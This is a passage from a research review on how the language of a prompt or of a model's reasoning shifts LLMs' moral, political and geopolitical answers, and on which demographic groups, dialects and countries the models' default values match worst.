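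Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of identity and language by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. Between one and four fewer verdicts per model changed than with the usual Chinese instruction, but many of the changes remained. Because the reductions were so small and the test used only 30 dilemmas, the result is weak evidence.

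The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese takes fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have deliberated less, which could have made their verdicts more lenient.

The translators sometimes adapted the setting as well as the words. In one dilemma, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform, and a text message became a WeChat link. Details like these may account for some of the input effect, since Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word can bring out local answers. The input effect probably isn't specific to one translator, though. When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit part with Google Translate and eight models, the reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the input effect was 3.4.

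Because the experiment is an intervention, it shows that the instruction changes verdicts. It gives weaker evidence that the reasoning itself causes the change, since the researchers could control only the models' written text, which may not reflect the computation behind a verdict. Written reasoning also can't fully explain language effects in general, because JEV, the model in the Saudi and American comparison, writes no text and its answers still changed with the language of the questions. Li and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so the leniency could be specific to Chinese or appear in any language other than English.

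Chinese reasoning also didn't make the models agree more with Chinese judgments. In the Chinese collection, the original annotations imply that the author acted wrongly in 50% of the dilemmas. Averaging the rates listed for the nine models, they judged the author wrong in 33% of the dilemmas when everything was in English and 30% when everything was in Chinese. The annotations don't come from a national sample, so this is only a rough comparison. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which studied moral judgments in six languages, likewise found only sparse links between models' judgments and the values of native speakers.

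### Choosing the reasoning language

Developers can largely determine which language a model reasons in by rewarding it during training for using that language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes models trained this way with GRPO, a reward-based training method. Models rewarded for reasoning in English did so 91% of the time. Models trained in a single other language and rewarded for reasoning in it did so 95% of the time. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same Korean prompt because one reasons about it in Korean and the other in English.

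Making a model reason in the local language doesn't seem to be an easy way to improve its alignment. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Japanese. On three tests of Japanese culture, changing the reasoning language by itself didn't improve cultural alignment and may have made it worse. *MET* (2026) found that forcing a small Qwen model to reason about moral problems in the user's language, without training it to do so, lowered its performance by 2.17 points on average.

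Reasoning in English also has drawbacks. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), models generally reason better in English but sometimes mistranslate the question, an error they would probably avoid by reasoning in the original language. *x1* (2026) proposes models that choose a reasoning language for each question, partly because a model can solve some maths problems in another language that it gets wrong in English.

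## Why the mismatch is larger for underrepresented groups

A model can match a country's average values fairly well and still match the values of many of its people poorly. Most studies so far compare models with national averages or distributions, so they can't show which groups the model matches poorly.

### Who the models match worst

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. The study compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel whom the European Social Survey interviewed in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, in English and without assigning it a persona. They took the model's most common answer to each question and gave every respondent a partial-credit score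 for agreement with it.

Everyone is compared with the same answers, so a higher score means that a person's views are closer to a model's default ones. Richer, better-educated and less religious people scored higher, as did people in white-collar jobs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the social group furthest below the average. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable, and women scored 0.01 higher than men. Sweden, the best-matched country, scored 0.09 higher than Bulgaria, the worst-matched.

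These gaps are small compared with the differences between models, whose average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. But the same groups tended to score higher across models.

A person's country explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Country explained at least as much as 15 social traits did together. Country and traits combined explained between 28% and 43%, so most of the variation is between people from the same country with the same traits. The national differences barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country the same social make-up, so Bulgaria's low score doesn't come mainly from having more people in poorly matched groups.

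In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found a similar pattern in the United States. It compared nine models with 60 American groups on 1,498 survey questions. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but it didn't eliminate the mismatch for any of these groups.

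In the European data, some models match older people better and others younger people, while in the Egyptian study the match was better for older people. The findings on class and education are more consistent, because both studies found differences in the same direction.

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models simulate 5,000 real respondents from the International Social Survey Programme, which runs a shared questionnaire in more than 30 countries. The models typically chose the same answer as the respondent 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. On religion and social inequality, the models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania.

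### Little text by the group, and text by outsiders

The usual explanation is that some groups write very little of the text that models learn from. If so, models should better match the values of people who spend more time online. In the European data, people who spend the most time online did score above average, but so did those who spend the least. This is the best direct test so far, and it only half supports the explanation. It doesn't refute it, because time online is a rough measure of how much someone writes, and more than a fifth of respondents gave no answer. The education and income gaps also fit the explanation, but they would fit several of the other causes below.

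Training a model for a region may not solve the mismatch. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports that even regional models lack local cultural alignment. The text that developers collect for a region may still come mostly from its better-off residents.

A model's training data can also contain plenty of text about a group but hardly any by its members. The model would then learn the group's reputation, and we'd expect it to exaggerate whatever the group is known for. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement...*, found this kind of exaggeration when they had three models predict the answers of 340 American survey respondents from six traits, including party. Only 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. Its average error on the five-point scale was 1.62 for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

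Republicans write a great deal themselves, so outsiders' text is at most part of the reason. GPT-5.4-mini also erred in the opposite direction, predicting that every respondent would agree. To isolate the effect of outsiders' text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text by a group and on text about it. None of the studies discussed here does that. If the explanation is right, prompting in the national language may not help much, because the majority probably also writes most of the text about a minority in that language.

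### Raters, and the answers they choose between

The raters used in preference tuning often come from a narrow part of the population, and the 2023 American study suggests that this affects whose views a model matches. OpenAI's untuned davinci model matched conservatives and liberals almost equally well, with scores of 0.773 and 0.774. The tuned text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, but the drop was larger for conservatives, who scored 0.683 compared with 0.721 for liberals. Tuned models in general moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the raters caused the shift.

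Recruiting raters from the missing groups isn't enough to fix the mismatch, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the reply they preferred from four options. In most sets, the replies differed along the two dimensions of the WVS map, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression.

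People's preferences varied widely in all five countries. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range, meaning at least as secular as the least secular model and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive one.

This lack of variety limits what a developer can learn from raters. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. A rater who has to choose between four secular replies can't show a preference for a religious one. When models produced four replies to a request in the normal way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained one that emphasised survival values. Asking a single model to write four replies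 "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers then tested four common methods for adjusting a model to people's preferences, using the prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset with demographically balanced raters. With PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, all four methods did poorly at moving a model towards any of the values. All four did much better with the more varied replies. Since only the replies changed, this is good evidence that the range of replies raters can choose from matters, as well as who the raters are.

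The team used the varied replies to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. The raters are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, a clear improvement on most earlier datasets, but national balance still leaves gaps. Indian participants in the survey, for example, used Hindi or English, so people who read only Tamil or Bengali couldn't take part.

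The models' lean also varied with the language of the prompt. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Indian participants' preferences, like everyone else's, centred on the balanced replies, so this shift doesn't necessarily make the models a better fit for them.

### When the most common answer replaces the others

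Even a model with good information about a minority can leave out that group's views by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 80% of a country picks answer A and 20% picks B. A minority makes up a fifth of the population, and only 10% of its members pick A, so 97.5% of everyone else picks A. The table compares three invented models by how often an answer matches a randomly chosen person's and how well the model's distribution of answers matches the group's.

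| How often the model answers A | Matches a person, whole country | Matches a person, minority | Distribution match, whole country | Distribution match, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, prompted in English | 56% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80%, prompted in the national language | 68% | 26% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100%, prompted in the national language | 80% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If the national language makes the model answer A every time (last row), the model matches far more people in the country as a whole than in the first row, but hardly anyone in the minority. The minority's score falls from 0.50 to 0.10, but the national distribution match stays at 0.80, so a researcher who reported only that figure would miss the drop.

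The middle row is in some ways more troubling. The model reproduces the national distribution perfectly instead of collapsing, yet the minority is still worse off than with the English prompt. Moving a model towards a country's views can move it away from the views of any group that disagrees with them.

Prompting in the national language can also help a minority. Many poor or religious people differ from a model's default English answers in the same direction as their country as a whole, but by more. If a prompt in Arabic makes a model's answers more religious, the match may improve most for the most religious Egyptians. The effect will depend on the question and the group, and the Egyptian study didn't split its group results by prompt language. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) examined survey predictions by social group and found that Spanish prompts improved some models' predictions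 and worsened others', which gives no reason to expect a general benefit.

Real models also concentrate their answers on a few options, though not always as completely as in the last row. When the prompt named no group, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. In Huang and Lee's study, 26% of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the three models predicted 0%, 1% and 5%. Wang and colleagues found that most models' answers were more concentrated than people's, though one Qwen model's were more evenly spread.

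Training a model on survey data can make this worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on WVS answers from up to 14 countries, deliberately including varied responses, and tested them on other respondents. Every model's average match rose, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the average number of different options the models used per question across personas fell from 2.1–2.7 to 1.1–1.7, compared with 3.6 for people. After training on all 14 countries, five of the six models picked the most common human answer more often than people did.

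The answer a model converges on isn't always the most common one among respondents. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much".

Zhang, Xu and Zhang also describe a Nigerian persona whose match fell after training in every model family. In the worst case, a Qwen model, it dropped from 51.5 to 37.6. They chose this persona as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur, only that a rising average can hide a large one. They tested only one kind of training, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the wider literature, also concludes that alignment training makes the values in models' answers more uniform.

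### Dialects and minority languages as prompts

Prompting in "the local language" normally means using the national standard, such as the Modern Standard Arabic in the Egyptian study. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) notes that everyday spoken Arabic differs within countries as well as between them. A prompt in standard Arabic draws on text by people who write it, who are likely to be better educated than average.

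Prompting in a dialect may not help if the model handles that dialect poorly. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) examines Sa'idi Arabic, the second most spoken dialect in Egypt, which is associated with the south, including Aswan. Most language tools for "Egyptian Arabic" are built on the speech of educated people in Cairo. Sa'idi speakers face prejudice, and some avoid writing in their dialect even online. As a result, models are trained on little of it and handle it poorly, which gives people another reason not to use it.

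The researchers took Sa'idi sentences and, in most cases, changed a single feature, such as the future tense marker, to its Cairo equivalent. They also made a version with a meaningless form in the same place. Four of the five models rated the Cairo version most probable about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. The fifth, Llama 3.1, did so about half the time. When the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one in about 90% of cases, so the models distinguished Sa'idi forms from meaningless ones but treated them as unlikely.

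On knowledge tests, three of the models also did somewhat worse overall with Sa'idi features than with Cairo ones, though this varied by model. However, in a separate set of sentences translated into several varieties, the models generally preferred standard Arabic but ranked Aswan's version above Cairo's, perhaps because the Aswan translations are closer to standard Arabic.

This evidence doesn't measure values, but it suggests a dilemma for someone in Aswan. If they write a prompt in standard Arabic, the model draws mostly on text written by other groups, and if they write it in Sa'idi Arabic, the model has very little text to draw on.

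Few studies of values use dialects or minority languages. The NileChat study comes closest, but it had no standard Arabic prompts to compare with its dialect prompts. The Swiss study of popular votes included Romansh, a minority language. Most other research on dialects and minority languages has tested something other than values. The Arabic dialogue study has models choose the culturally appropriate reply in conversations from 13 countries, and *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) covers restaurant and product recommendations in Indian English, Southern American English and a mix of Hindi and English.

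Researchers often have a model translate their prompts, but models can produce sentences no speaker would say. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 Bavarian speakers rated AI-written sentences in their dialect. They judged several rather negatively, including some with invented dialect forms or only one dialect word. A poor result with such prompts might reflect the translation rather than anything the model has learned about Bavarians.

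### Are some groups simply harder to predict?

A group can also score low because its members disagree with one another. Suppose that a model answers 3 on a five-point scale. In group X, 80% of people answer 2 and 20% answer 3. In group Y, 30% answer 1, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 5. The model's partial-credit score is 0.80 for X and 0.70 for Y. Y's score is lower even though no single answer would suit Y better than 3. Answering 2 would have raised X's score to 0.95, so only X's score reflects a mismatch in values.

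This gives a simple test for studies like the European one, where a model gives everyone the same answer. Under partial credit, the best single answer for a group is its median, so researchers can score each group's median on every question and measure how far the model's score falls below that. If the shortfall is larger for poor people than for rich people, the model fits poor people worse, but if it is the same for both, poor people's answers are only harder to predict.

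Wightman and colleagues also tested whether people who give extreme answers score low for that reason alone. They calculated how each group would score against an imaginary model that always picks the middle of the scale. This didn't reproduce the main pattern, though it could explain part of it for some groups. The check doesn't fully settle the matter, because a group split between both ends of the scale is just as extreme as one united at one end.

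When a language model is given each person's traits, the fair comparison is with a statistical model that uses the same traits. Huang and Lee fitted one to part of their sample and tested it on the rest. On vaccine safety, its average error was 0.70, compared with 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The statistical model had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question, but its lower error shows that the traits contain information that Claude used badly.

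Their figures also show that Republicans were easier to predict than Claude's errors suggest. From the same six traits, GPT-5.4-mini's average error for Republicans was 0.86, about half of Claude's 1.62. GPT-5.4-mini still did worse for Republicans than for Democrats (0.86 against 0.61), which could be because Republicans are harder to predict. To find out, we'd need to compare a language model's errors with the statistical model's separately for each party.

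Across countries, predictability accounted for most of the link that Eriksson and colleagues found between development and error. It may matter just as much within countries.

The survey answers may also be misleading for some groups. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents called "political freedom" not very important when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when a question described a concrete situation. They may not have known the term. If people with less schooling are less familiar with survey vocabulary, a model could appear to disagree with them when it doesn't.

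### Profiles, conversations and value-based personas

If changing the prompt language doesn't bring a model's answers closer to a group's values, a user or developer can describe the person in the prompt instead. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 WVS respondents, including their age, education, occupation and continent, and asked 55 survey questions in English. For five of the seven models, adding a profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's own by 0.03 to 0.27.

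The researchers then measured how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. If the model's answers were replaced with those of a random member of the group, this would happen about half the time. It happened for 81% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83% with Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the best average match.

Some of this is unavoidable. A careful forecaster who knew only someone's age, education and job would also guess something close to the group's typical answer, because that's the best guess available. Such guesses are less accurate for people who differ from their group. But models also move towards the group when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding profiles lowered the average correlation by 0.05 and still pulled its predictions for 69% of people towards the centre of their group.

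Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, in which the same traits came up indirectly, reduced the pull towards the group's centre in all seven models, from an average of 66% of people to 44%. At least part of this drop may be noise rather than better treatment of individuals, because random errors would also move answers away from the centre. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, but its correlation with the real people also fell, from 0.61 to 0.54 with career conversations and 0.57 with investment ones.

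Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe people by their values instead of their demographics. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw real WVS respondents from the target country.
2. Turn each person's answers to the questions behind the WVS map into short descriptions of their values.
3. Have the model answer other WVS questions as that person.
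4. Average the model's answer probabilities over all the people drawn.

They tested 12 models on ten countries, from the United Kingdom and Sweden to Ghana and Jordan, and measured how far the predicted national average was from the real one. For most combinations of model and country, value-based personas gave smaller errors than naming the country or listing demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana, so the gap between these countries and ones like the United Kingdom narrowed substantially. Most of the benefit came from the first few personas.

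The predicted answers still varied less than people's, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. Suppose a model gives five options probabilities of 4/90/4/1/1, for an average answer of 2.05. The correction first flattens these to about 13/61/13/6.5/6.5, which adds variety but also raises the average to 2.32, closer to the middle of the scale. It then shifts probability towards the lower options, giving about 19/65/10/3.5/2.5, which restores the average of 2.05 and keeps much of the added variety. Abels and colleagues set the amount of flattening for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones.

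In the example with A and B, a model could match the national spread by answering B exactly 20% of the time and still assign B to the wrong fifth of the population. Abels and colleagues scored whole countries, so we don't know whether their personas help minorities within those countries, and a small experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives reason for doubt. When they added a person's WVS-based values to the demographic profile, GPT-5.1's answers were pulled towards the group for 93% of people, up from 81%.

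The method also needs survey answers from the people it is meant to represent. The WVS provides these for Ghana, but for a small linguistic minority that few interviewers reach, someone would first have to run the survey. They could then use the results directly for any question in the survey, so value-based personas would be useful mainly for predicting answers to new questions. The personas should be compared on that task with a simple statistical model given the same answers, but Abels and colleagues compared them only with other kinds of prompts.

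## Which questions change with the language

AlKhamissi and colleagues claimed that models fit populations worse on culturally sensitive topics, but their 30 questions were too few and too oddly worded to settle it. Many people would also expect the prompt language to matter most on such topics. To test either idea, we have to measure separately:

- how much people disagree about a question, between countries or within them
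- how much a model's answer changes with the prompt language
- how far the answer in the local language is from the local population's.

How much a model's answer changes with the language doesn't necessarily show how well it fits a country's values. A model that accepts divorce in every language is poorly aligned with a country that rejects it, even though its answer is always the same. A clumsy translation could change the answer even to a question on which people everywhere agree.

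### Work and family vary, women's jobs don't

Labat and colleagues measured most carefully how much answers change with the language. They took their questions from the European Values Study, a survey similar to the WVS. Human translators had already written the versions in each language, and interviewers had used them with real respondents. The researchers matched 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and tested the 24 with a five-point scale.

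The 5,760 versions of each question include all 120 orders of the five options. In a first round, 32 open models answered 10 questions. Only seven gave their most frequent answer in more than 40% of versions, twice the rate expected from random picking. These seven then answered the other 14 questions. They all have 7 to 72 billion parameters and are tuned to follow instructions.

The study tests whether models behave like polyglots, which give the same answer in every language, or like multitudes, which give a stable answer within each language but different answers between languages. Most of the 32 models fit neither description because they answered erratically in every language.

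The share of versions with the most frequent answer can't distinguish a multitude from an erratic model, because both score low. Labat and colleagues therefore also used entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. They merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree. Entropy is then 0 bits if the answer never varies and 1.58 bits if all three are equally common. The part that language explains, called mutual information, is

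I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

where H(R) is the entropy of the answers over all versions and H(R | L) is the average entropy within a single language. A model that always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four has an entropy of 1 bit, and language explains all of it. A model that agrees in half of the versions in every language also has an entropy of 1 bit, but language explains none of it.

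Averaged over the 24 questions, language explained between 0.19 and 0.35 bits, depending on the model. The order of the options explained between 0.21 and 0.26 bits, more than language did for four of the seven models. Labat and colleagues rank language first for every model after adjusting the measure to account for there being 120 orders and only eight languages. Some adjustment makes sense because a variable with 120 values can look informative by chance, but the order of the options still matters.

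Language affected the answers to some questions much more than others, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average number of bits that language explained, and the most frequent answer in each of the 56 combinations of seven models and eight languages.

| Statement | Bits explained by language | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 0.56 | 31 | 16 | 9 |
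| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 0.39 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| Employers should prefer nationals to immigrants when jobs are scarce | 0.26 | 16 | 6 | 34 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
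| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The top four questions are about work and family duties. These subjects divide people, but few would call them taboo. On women's right to a job and on homosexual parents, which are much more sensitive subjects in many countries, each model gave almost the same answers in every language, and the models also agreed with one another. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if sensitivity made answers depend on the language.

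The question about preference for nationals is also sensitive, but language explained only about as much of the variation in the answers as it did for the average question. Much of the disagreement was between models. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the statement in seven of the eight languages, and Qwen2.5-72B disagreed with it in seven.

Labat and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may explain the uniform answers. Developers commonly tell raters to reject harmful replies, and raters may count sexist or homophobic statements, or damage to the environment, as harmful. Raters may have no such rule about whether work should come before leisure. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the untuned models' answers were too erratic for a useful comparison.

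The study didn't compare the answers with people's, so it doesn't show how well the models fit any population. But if Russians are less accepting of homosexual parents than Norwegians, a model that approves in both languages will fit Russians worse, and asking in Russian won't help. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also found that models tend to give socially progressive answers. The eight languages are all European, so a test with Arabic or Hindi might have found more variation.

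### Religion improves most when the prompt names the country

Wedgwood and colleagues compared language models' answers with people's in a study presented at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey (WVS). The study covered 13 pairs of languages and countries. Arabic, Spanish and English were each paired with three countries, French with Canada, Hindi with India, Russian with Russia and Chinese with China.

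The baseline was each model's answer in English with no country named. For every other prompt, Wedgwood and colleagues measured how far the answer moved from the baseline, and how much closer it came to the survey respondents:

gain = distance from baseline to respondents − distance from new answer to respondents

All distances run from 0 to 1. A negative gain means the new answer fits people worse than the English answer did. The table compares prompts that only used the local language with prompts that also asked the model to predict how someone from the country would answer.

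| | Movement, language only | Gain, language only | Movement, country prediction | Gain, country prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone moved the models' answers about half as far as changing language and country together, but almost none of that movement brought them closer to the answers of people who speak the language. For three of the four models, the answers moved slightly further away. Prompting in the local language therefore doesn't necessarily help on questions whose answers change a lot between languages.

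For all four models, the clearest gain from country predictions was on religion and science, where it reached 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 and 0.175 for Gemini. Some of the largest improvements were on belief in God and God's importance in life. On questions about work and economic fairness, GPT-5.4 gained 0.111 and Gemini gained 0.130. Qwen3 gained 0.090 on gender and equality.

Questions about trust in institutions and about democracy remained difficult for the models. Qwen3 did slightly worse than its baseline on both topics. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in institutions for India than Indians reported, and it did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Some of this error may come from the benchmark, since people may overstate their trust where criticising the government is risky.

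These results show where naming a country helps most, not where models fit best. The gain depends partly on how far the English answer was from people's own answers. If the distance on religion fell from 0.50 to 0.31 and the distance on trust stayed at 0.25 (invented figures), religion would have the larger gain but still the worse fit. Likewise, Jordan gained the most for three of the four models, while Britain, Canada and the United States, whose people are closer to the models' default answers, gained little or nothing.

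### Rights and migration in CIVICS

Survey questions are short and neutral, but people usually encounter these subjects in statements from parties, ministries or campaign groups. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024), in *CIVICS*, collected 699 such statements on LGBTQI rights, immigration, social welfare, disability rights and surrogacy. Native or near-native speakers selected them from German, Italian, French, Turkish and English sources covering eight countries. The team asked five chat models whether each statement was true, using the original wording and, for non-English statements, also an English translation. One of the five, Command-R, then classified all the replies, including its own, as agreement, disagreement or refusal.

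The models are long out of date, but the pattern is similar to the one in the European survey questions. They mostly endorsed statements on LGBTQI rights and rejected many on immigration, particularly those from Italian sources. They disagreed most on immigration statements in Turkish and Italian. The original statements aren't translations of each other, though. A German far-right party wrote some and an Italian LGBTQI group wrote others, so a difference between German and Italian results may come from the content rather than the language.

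Pistilli and colleagues counted 351 refusals. LGBTQI rights had the most, with 110, compared with 75 for immigration, but the dataset also has more statements on LGBTQI rights. Per answer, the refusal rate was about 6% for LGBTQI rights, immigration and disability rights, 5% for social welfare and under 2% for surrogacy. Disability rights are hardly taboo, so these rates are weak evidence that the models refused because a topic was sensitive. One model, Qwen1.5, produced 257 of the refusals, and its most common refusal phrase in English was about lacking access to real-time information.

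The prompt's language affected refusals more clearly than the topic did. The models refused about 3% of the German statements in German and 8% of the same statements in English. They refused 4% of the Italian statements in Italian and 9% in English.

### Wars, leaders and territory in rival languages

Disputes between states are a harder test because each side's account is more common in its own language. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about seven subjects on which the United States and China compete, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade. A later version covers models from 2026.

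Each question had two mirrored forms, because models often agree with whatever the prompt suggests. For example, one form stated that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other swapped "preserve" and "undermine". Answers were scored from −2 (most favourable to China) to 2 (most favourable to the United States), so a model that agrees with both forms gets an average of zero. All 11 models moved towards China when asked in Mandarin instead of English, by 0.84 on average. Portuguese, the language of neither side, moved them by only 0.12 in the same direction, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

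That shift is about a fifth of the scale, and all the models' answers moved in the same direction. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, language moved answers to value questions by only 0.105 to 0.137 of the scale, even counting movements in any direction. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but answers about geopolitical disputes seem more sensitive to language than answers to the average value question.

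*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) covered far more languages. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned towards Ukraine, but it ranged from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. It was −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

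Vaguer answers in languages that a model handles poorly would also bring the score closer to zero. This could explain the result for Sango, but probably not for Russian or Mandarin, which have plenty of training text. The translations were automatic, with only automatic checks.

Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared the scores with opinion polls. In the 35 countries with data, people tended to view Russia more favourably where the scores were less pro-Ukrainian (a correlation of 0.57). This is some evidence that the changes follow real differences between populations, but it doesn't show that the answers are close to anyone's views. The score of −45 in Russian still leans heavily towards Ukraine, which few would expect of a representative sample of Russians.

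Even the script of a prompt can affect a model's answers. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o to rate countries and their leaders in English, in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, and in traditional Chinese, the main script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. DeepSeek rated China and Xi Jinping higher in Chinese than in English, especially in simplified Chinese. This suggests that a model's answers depend on who wrote its training text as well as on the language. Chupilkin cites evidence that Chinese state-coordinated media appears in training data and that further training on it can shift a model's answers, but nobody has traced the effects in these studies to particular texts.

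Other studies found weaker effects. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that models rarely changed sides in disputes between countries when prompts switched from English to French, Russian or Chinese. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model consistently supported Korea in disputes with Japan and China, whatever the language of the question. Counting how often a model changes sides can miss a shift like the one on Ukraine, where the models kept the same side in all 112 languages and only the strength of their agreement changed.

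Some counts exaggerate the effect of language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, had perfect scores in both languages. The 15 therefore seem to include Qwen3 Max, which looks consistent because it scored 0 out of 10 in both languages.

### When the model refuses in only one language

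Refusals are a particular problem on sensitive subjects, because most alignment scores leave them out. Suppose a model prompted in English scores 0.85 on 80 ordinary questions and 0.60 on 20 sensitive ones, for an average of 0.80. Prompted in Arabic, it scores the same on the ordinary questions but refuses the sensitive ones. A researcher who drops the refusals would report an average of 0.85 in Arabic, a gain of 0.05 from local-language prompting, even though the model's answers were no better aligned.

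Refusal rates can differ widely between languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In the paper's own test on Swiss popular votes, when the prompt contained only a short summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of questions in German and 54% in Romansh. When the prompt contained the full official booklet, it refused 13% in German. Refusals therefore depend on the length of the prompt as well as its subject and language.

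In the same test, a Mistral model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. If all the refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would be 48%, and if they all counted as yes, it would be about 90%. Even the lower figure is higher than the German one, though the size of the language effect is very uncertain. Few studies report such lower and upper bounds.

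Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in that condition, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. It refused most often in Arabic. The researchers compare each answer with the baseline for the same question, so refusals can't create a gain as they do in the example above. But the two models' averages cover different questions, and the ones missing for Gemini may well be among the most sensitive.

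Counting refusals as neutral answers can understate how far a model leans when it does take a side. In Guey and colleagues' study, a model from ByteDance declined to take sides in 58% of its answers, including about 79% of those on the South China Sea but 27% of those on trade. Its average score was −1.70 across the answers that took a side. Counting the rest as zero brings the average to about −0.7, which makes the model look less than half as favourable to China.

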